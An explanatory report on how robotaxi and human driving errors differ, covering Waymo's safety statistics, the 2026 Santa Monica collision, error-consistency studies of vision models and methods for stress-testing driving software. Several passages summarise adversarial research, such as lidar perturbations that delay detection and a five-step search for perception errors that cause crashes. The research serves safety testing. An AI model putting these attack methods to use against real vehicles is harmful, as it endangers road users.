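Human drivers cause many crashes that have nothing to do with difficult scenes. Abdel-Aty and Ding attribute 19.8% of the human drivers' crashes to inattention or poor driving behavior, compared with 1.8% for vehicles with automation. Waymo, citing NHTSA data, lists speeding, impaired driving, distraction and unbelted passengers as the top causes of deaths. At 29 m/s (104 km/h), a driver who looks at a phone or nods off for two seconds travels 58 m without seeing the road. Alcohol slows drivers' reactions and impairs their judgment, but software isn't affected by alcohol or fatigue.

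People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it. A driver waiting to turn may glance toward an approaching motorcycle, see no car, and pull out in front of it. Crash researchers call this "looked but failed to see". The driver's attention was on something else, usually larger vehicles. An object detector doesn't have these attention lapses because it processes the whole image every time, though it can miss the motorcycle for other reasons.

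Closing speed is another weakness, because looming is slight at a distance. Suppose a driver notices it once the image of the car ahead grows by 0.003 radians (0.17 degrees) per second. With W as the car's width and V as the closing speed, the driver then notices at a distance of

Z = √(WV/0.003).

If the car ahead is 1.8 m wide and only 2 m/s slower, this distance is 35 m. At 29 m/s, that is a gap of 1.2 seconds, which leaves little time to react if the car ahead then brakes. If the car ahead has stopped, the driver notices at 132 m, only 18 m more than the stopping distance calculated earlier for this speed. Brake lights and other cues often give drivers earlier warning, and radar and lidar don't depend on looming.

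A robotaxi avoids several common human errors but makes others that people rarely make. Waymo's record suggests that, on the streets where it operates, the human errors its cars avoid cause far more injuries than the new ones they make. The same may not be true of other companies' robotaxis, and Waymo's record is weak evidence about driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's.

### The Santa Monica collision

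On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Land Line reports that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, she had got out of the right rear door of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed quickly between that car and the one ahead. Police said she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

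Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before hitting a child, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). Waymo also claims that a human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that this figure comes from a peer-reviewed model provided by Waymo, so it is an estimate.

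By a rough calculation, the claim implies that the human would have started braking only about a quarter of a second later than the Waymo, if both approached at 17 mph and braked at 8 m/s². If the Waymo took half a second to react, the human took about three quarters of a second. That is less than half the 1.6 seconds that Schoettle assumed for a human driver, so the human in Waymo's model doesn't seem unusually slow.

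The claim assumes that the person would also have approached at 17 mph. On the same figures, the human driver would have stopped before reaching the girl from 13 mph (21 km/h), and the Waymo from 16 mph (26 km/h). A careful driver might have slowed down after noticing children, a crossing guard and a line of cars with doors that could open, and a quicker reaction can make up for only part of a higher approach speed.

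NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school during drop-off, including whether it kept to the speed limit (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The NTSB began a separate investigation and had not determined a probable cause as of September 2026.

The robotaxi stopped almost immediately after the impact. Santa Monica Lookout reports that a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco had moved off by itself with a woman trapped underneath, but the situation in Santa Monica was much easier for the software because the girl got up and walked to the kerb.

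### One fault in every car

NHTSA estimates that 3,067 vehicles used the same driving system as the car in Santa Monica. If that system approaches schools too fast, all of those vehicles probably do. Human errors are largely independent, since one driver's glance at a phone doesn't make other drivers look at theirs. Fog or a holiday evening can cause many human crashes at once, but drivers still react differently from one another.

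Suppose 3,000 human drivers each face the same rare situation once a year, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. About 30 will fail each year, rarely fewer than 19 or more than 41. Now suppose 3,000 robotaxis face it, and each year there is a 1% chance that their shared software contains a fault that makes every car fail. The average is still 30 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the remaining year there are 3,000. A good safety record is therefore less reassuring for the fleet than for independent drivers.

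A real fault usually affects only some encounters, but it can still cause several failures, as Waymo's recalls show. Two of the company's cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes, and seven drove into closed freeway lanes on one day. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they can be too narrow when one fault causes several crashes.

A new software release can also introduce a fault that earlier mileage doesn't reflect. Waymo combines all its software versions in one comparison because dividing the miles among them would make the results less certain. At three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would average one about every 23 weeks. If an update doubled the rate, the average wait would still be more than 11 weeks. Minor crashes would reveal the problem sooner if the fault causes those too.

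One clear advantage of shared software is that an update can correct a fault in every car within days or weeks, whereas when one human driver learns from a mistake, the others don't.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report a statistically significant death rate, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. It has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, Waymo's software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can only test crashes that people have had, so they can't reveal deaths from failures peculiar to the software.

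If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of none in N miles is e^(−rN). The highest rate still compatible with no deaths, at 95% confidence, makes this probability 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/N ≈ 3/N.

The IIHS study recorded no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, which puts the upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. The human-driven vehicles in the study were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

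A common US benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing a lower rate takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million figure, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. The national benchmark also includes freeways and rural roads where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

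These distances also apply only if the system is much safer than people. A system with a true death rate only 20% below the benchmark would typically need about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite an analysis by Kalra and Paddock, which estimated that demonstrating reliability takes hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. The software would change many times over that distance, so the early miles would come from versions no longer on the road.

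## What research would characterise these failures

Researchers have to test people and driving systems on the same scenes and compare their errors one by one, because crash rates can't show whether a person would have made the same mistake. They also need ways to find failures before a crash reveals them.

### Whether people and models make the same errors

Two observers can each be right about 90% of images and still fail on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which shows how far two observers' errors fall on the same images. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is

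c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is how often they actually agree in this sense, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means that two observers agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. If each observer is 90% accurate, they agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 95% of the time, κ is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72. Over 1,000 images, each would make 100 errors, and they would share 75 of them instead of the 10 expected by chance.

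Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks and with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The table shows the results for 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

| Pair | Error consistency (κ) |
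|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks tended to make errors on the same images as each other, and these errors overlapped little with people's. In one test, two networks with different designs had a κ of 0.793, where 0 means they agreed no more than chance predicts on which images they got right or wrong, and 1 means they agreed completely. This matters for cars that use a second network as a backup. If two networks were each 90% accurate and had that κ, they would both be wrong on about 8% of images, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

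Measuring error consistency takes many trials. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated confidence intervals for earlier results and found that the gap between people and models held up but many differences between models did not. Even with 400 trials, the interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy near 75%, because observers who make few errors have few to compare.

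Unequal accuracy also limits κ. If a person is right 90% of the time and a model 70%, they must disagree on at least 20% of the images, so κ can't exceed 0.41. A low value may reflect the model's lower accuracy as well as a different way of seeing.

### Texture and shape

The images with mismatched shape and texture come from research on how people and networks recognise objects. People shown these images nearly always name the shape. A standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

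Newer models have narrowed this gap. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with people on a benchmark of distorted images. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape rather than the texture, leaving out answers that match neither.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
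|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large transformer | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on images and captions | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Other researchers had suggested that Imagen resembled people because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues point out that it also shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Blurring the images made OpenCLIP more like people too, without retraining. The blur that produced the closest match roughly corresponded to the detail people can see in 200 milliseconds, so part of the earlier difference between models and people arose because the models had more detail to work with.

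Blurring also made OpenCLIP less accurate. Using it to make a driving system's errors more human-like would seriously reduce the system's accuracy, because an adult 100 m away is only 17 pixels tall in the camera used as an example earlier.

Training can also change the bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 came close to the human level of shape bias after training that imitated how human vision develops.

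However, a high shape bias does not prove that a model perceives shape as people do. The score leaves out accuracy, so a model can score well by getting the shape right in a few images and giving answers that match neither shape nor texture in the rest. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing texture from the background raised models' scores even though the object's shape stayed the same. People also have trouble with the test images. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), human agreement on the texture cues was 0.29 for the standard images and 0.80 for a redesigned set, where 1 is perfect.

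These tests use still pictures shown for a fifth of a second, and the depth-error comparisons described earlier also used still photographs. A driver watches a scene for several seconds, moves through it and has to judge where things are going. In Tempe, the decisive error was failing to predict a pedestrian's path, which no single image could have tested. Song and colleagues used moving road scenes but tested only people. Research on driving needs to compare the errors of people and driving software on the same moving, three-dimensional scenes.

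### Degrading the sensor data in steps

Another way to characterise a failure is to make the sensor data gradually worse and record when the system stops working. If the distance d to each point is known, software can add fog to a clear image by changing each pixel's brightness from I to

I e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd)),

where A is the brightness of the fog and β its thickness. On a scale from 0 to 255, a dark car with a brightness of 60 at a distance of 60 m rises to about 212 in white fog with β = 0.025 per metre, and to about 245 with β = 0.05. Running a detector on the same scene at many values of β shows how much fog it can tolerate. Researchers can make similar series for blur, noise, rain and missing lidar points.

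On still images, the best models now tolerate such distortions better than people do on average (see the last column of the table), but their errors still differ from people's. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of distorted images, the error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

One way to compare how robust driving models are is to divide each model's score on degraded data by its score on clean data. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, the camera-radar method CRN kept about 74% of its precision under strong camera blur. That percentage applies only to the strength of blur they chose, so it can't be compared with results from a benchmark that uses milder blur.

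Most benchmarks also measure a detector's accuracy but not its delay. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) examined the delay in Apollo and Autoware. Detection took longer when the software found more objects, and in Apollo, the stage that combines sensor data has to wait for the lidar result. Crowded scenes are rare in the usual test data, where Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 lidar frames.

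Pham and colleagues altered lidar frames to produce extra detections, changing fewer than 670 points at a time. This increased the average delay by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9%. A car at 15 m/s travels only 17 cm in 11.5 milliseconds. But if the lidar completes ten scans a second and the software drops a frame that takes too long, the car travels another 1.5 m before the next one arrives. The missing frames also caused large errors in the predicted paths of other road users.

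Uniform artificial degradation may be easier or harder for the detector than real weather, because real fog is patchy and spray moves with the lorry that throws it up. An average score gives a missed child directly ahead no more weight than a missed parked car across the street, so researchers have to include the planner in the test to find out which errors cause crashes.

### Searching for failures

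Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If a system fails in one of every million simulated scenes, researchers need a million runs on average to find one failure. A search algorithm instead uses the result of each run to choose the next one.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. An algorithm chooses a series of disturbances x₁ to x_T, such as noise in successive lidar scans, and tries to maximise

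log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

among the series that cause a failure. Here p is the probability of each disturbance, assuming that they are independent. A failure that takes ten disturbances, each with a probability of one half, is almost a thousand times as likely as one that takes a single one-in-a-million disturbance. Researchers would therefore want to fix the first one sooner.

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, used reinforcement learning for this kind of search. They added simulated rain, fog and snow to recorded lidar data and looked for sequences of disturbances that made the software lose track of objects or mispredict their paths. Their method found failures that were more likely, and that needed smaller disturbances, than those found by the comparison methods. Whether these failures are as likely on a real road depends on how well the simulated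 weather matches real weather.

Researchers who can calculate how a small change in the scene affects the outcome can follow that gradient toward a failure. Cao and colleagues optimised the shape of their traffic cone for two detectors whose inner workings they knew. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial planners, because they can see only the inputs and outputs.

Perception error models reduce the computation needed for the search. They start with the true positions of all objects and add the kinds of errors that a real detector makes, which avoids simulating light and laser pulses. In a good model, errors have to depend on an object's distance, size and visibility, and on what the detector did a moment earlier. A model that treated every frame as independent would produce too few long gaps in detection.

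Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, trained such a model on the output of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. They used it to tune their test system so that it could cope with typical errors. Then they searched for errors that would score well on standard measures of perception but still cause a crash. The search has five steps:

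1. Run the simulated scene with perfect perception.
2. Run it again once for each other vehicle, hiding that vehicle from the planner the whole time. Keep the vehicles whose absence leads to a collision.
3. For each of these, find the latest moment at which the vehicle can disappear and still be hit. Suppose the scene lasts 10 seconds. If hiding the vehicle from the fifth second onward causes a crash, try 7.5 seconds. If that doesn't, try 6.25. Each run halves the remaining range, so six runs narrow it to 0.16 seconds.
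4. Find the earliest moment at which the vehicle can reappear without preventing the crash, in the same way. The result is a short gap in detection, for example from 6.3 to 8.1 seconds.
5. Restore detection for a random part of the gap, with small errors in the vehicle's position and heading. Keep the change if the perception score rises and the car still crashes, then repeat.

The halving in steps 3 and 4 quickly brings the search close to the boundary between safe driving and a crash. Random changes to perfect perception would rarely reach that boundary, because the planner can handle most small errors.

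Sadeghi and colleagues found such errors for two planners in five city and highway scenes in CARLA. Their results expose a weakness in common scoring methods, which may give a detector that misses a car in 20 of 100 frames a similar score whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. A tracker can keep track of the car through scattered misses, but at ten frames a second, 20 consecutive misses last two seconds, and the tracker in these tests deleted an object after one second without a detection. The researchers therefore also used a score that penalises the longest gap.

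The failures were isolated, meaning that similar patterns of errors usually did not cause a crash. This suggests that random testing would miss them, but also that a real detector might rarely produce them. The search can show that a dangerous error is possible, but not how often it happens. It requires a separate perception stage, so it doesn't work on end-to-end models. These tests also included only cars, not pedestrians or cyclists.

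### Simulated sensors and their gap to real ones

Testing a whole driving system, including its detectors, requires simulated camera images and lidar points. Older simulators render these from hand-built models of streets. Reconstructions such as those used by Gao and colleagues use recorded drives to generate the view from a slightly different path. A learned world model predicts what the sensors would record next, given the car's actions. Waymo introduced one in 2026, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera and lidar data. Such models can produce scenes that a fleet has rarely recorded, such as a flooded street, but the data may look convincing without being physically correct.

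Researchers can measure how closely simulated sensor data matches real data by recreating a recorded drive in simulation and running the same detector on both versions. They need to compare which objects the detector misses as well as its accuracy. Suppose it misses 100 of 1,000 objects in each version, but only 40 of them are the same objects. The detector is 90% accurate on both versions, and its results agree for 88% of the objects. If the misses were independent, the results would still agree for about 82%. Error consistency, which measures agreement beyond that level, is therefore only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

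A third test is whether the car behaves the same way in simulation as on a test track. A small difference in the images may not affect a detector but may still change when the planner brakes. Researchers can run the same manoeuvre in both settings and compare the braking times and distances. None of these comparisons can validate a simulated scene that has no real recording, and world models would be most useful for such scenes.

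The lack of real-world testing matters most in research on attacks. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that only 15 included any real-world testing, and even fewer tested in varied weather and light. Some of those 15 tested only individual sensors or objects, so fewer still must have tested a whole vehicle driving itself on a road. They found no study of attacks that degrade a sensor gradually over months or years.

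Practical obstacles explain much of this. Road tests need a closed track, safety drivers and a car fitted with measuring equipment, and companies rarely let outsiders examine how their software combines sensors. An attack on several sensors also requires expertise in signal processing, machine learning and car engineering, which few research groups have.

Common simulators can't fully replace such tests, because they don't model many of the physical details that determine whether an attack works. For example, Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on a camera and a lidar by pasting pictures of pedestrians into camera images and adding matching points to the lidar data. They did not model how air weakens a laser beam, how a bright beam saturates a camera, or how the camera's filter blocks most infrared light. The experiment shows that the software would accept these false signals, but not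 that an attacker could produce them on a street.

### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. In June 2025 it relaxed the rules, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Operators of automated cars no longer have to report most minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, and makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules as well as safer driving.

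The reports also leave out the distance driven, the recorded sensor data and the software's predictions, which researchers would need to explain a failure. The NTSB relied on the software's recorded predictions to explain the Tempe crash.

Crash reports also omit dangerous events that end without a collision, such as the closed-lane incidents that Waymo disclosed in November 2026. Companies could report near misses using a fixed definition, such as a time to contact of less than one second.

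Near misses would also give researchers more events to count. If events are independent, the typical random error in a count of n is about √n. This is 58% of the count for three serious crashes and 6% for 300 near misses. But near misses help predict crashes only if the two have the same causes. A car that often brakes late for parked vehicles may have many near misses and never be in the rare kind of crash that kills a pedestrian.

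Collecting more data does not by itself reveal new kinds of failure. The chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional says less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, Tech Brew reports. In the same article, Ed Olson, the chief executive of May Mobility, which also develops automated vehicles, argues that companies can't prepare for every rare case by collecting examples, because new cases keep appearing.

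### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for instance because fog blocks a sensor or a designer overlooked a situation. It divides driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The examples in the table come from cases described earlier, except those in the "safe" column, which are invented.

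| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a crosswalk in daylight, after successful tests | Floodwater on a fast road, after Waymo's incident in April 2026 |
| **Unknown** | An unusual vehicle that nobody has tested but that the car avoids | A pickup towed backwards at an angle, before December 2023 |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups. They find unknown hazards through searches and field reports, and can then make them safe by redesigning the system or restricting where the car drives. But a software update can make a known scenario less safe, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with stopped school buses.

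Nobody can list the unknown hazards, but the incidents already on record give a rough idea of how many remain. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, puts the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind at about

(number of kinds seen exactly once)/(total number of incidents).

If a company has recorded 40 incidents and 10 of them are each the only one of their kind, about a quarter of its future incidents will probably be of kinds it has not recorded before. The estimate assumes that the roads and software stay the same. It also depends on how finely the company divides incidents into kinds, so it is more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies.

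### A test for human counterparts

A study based on the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit could combine several of these methods. It would test whether the angle of a towed vehicle misleads the software, as the earlier reconstruction suggests, and whether it also misleads people.

On a closed track, researchers would use a car with cameras and lidar to record a tow truck pulling a pickup. They would make 500 two-second clips with the pickup at an angle and 500 matching clips with it straight, varying the speed, distance and light. The question for each clip would be whether any part of the pickup will be in the recording car's lane two seconds later. In half of each set, the tow truck would then move out of the lane, so always giving the same answer would not work.

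Forty licensed drivers would answer the question for all 1,000 clips. At six seconds per clip, this would take each driver 100 minutes, spread over several sessions. The researchers would first use a pilot test to adjust the difficulty until people answered correctly about 75% of the time, as Klein and colleagues recommend. The researchers would also run Autoware on the same recordings and read its answer from the path it predicts. If Waymo took part, the researchers could test its software as well.

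Half of the drivers would see a sharp, stereoscopic view, and the other half would see only what the car's camera recorded. If drivers answered well from the camera images but the software did not, the images must have contained enough information, and the software must have used it poorly. If only the drivers with the sharper view answered well, the camera would be part of the cause.

The main result would be how much the error rate rises when the pickup is at an angle. With 500 clips of each kind and an error rate near 25%, the study could measure this change for the software to within about 5 percentage points. Error consistency would show whether the software and people fail on the same clips. The researchers would decide in advance how to interpret the outcomes.

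| Errors when the pickup is at an angle | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Rise for the software but not for people | The failure has no human counterpart in this test |
| Rise for both, and the software shares errors with people about as often as people do with each other | The failure has a close human counterpart |
| Rise for both, but mostly on different clips | The situation is hard for both, probably for different reasons |

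If the software's accuracy differed greatly from people's, the researchers would compare κ with the highest value those accuracies allow. They would also calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the original clips.

People who have watched hundreds of tow trucks are better prepared than someone who meets one unexpectedly. A second experiment would therefore take drivers who weren't in the first and put them in a simulator for an ordinary trip, during which one angled pickup appears without warning. Each driver can be surprised only once, so this experiment needs more people. If none of 59 drivers hit the pickup, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of drivers would hit it under those conditions. They would then check on the track that the driving software's detectors respond to the simulated pickup as they do to the real one, and run the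 software through the same simulated trip.
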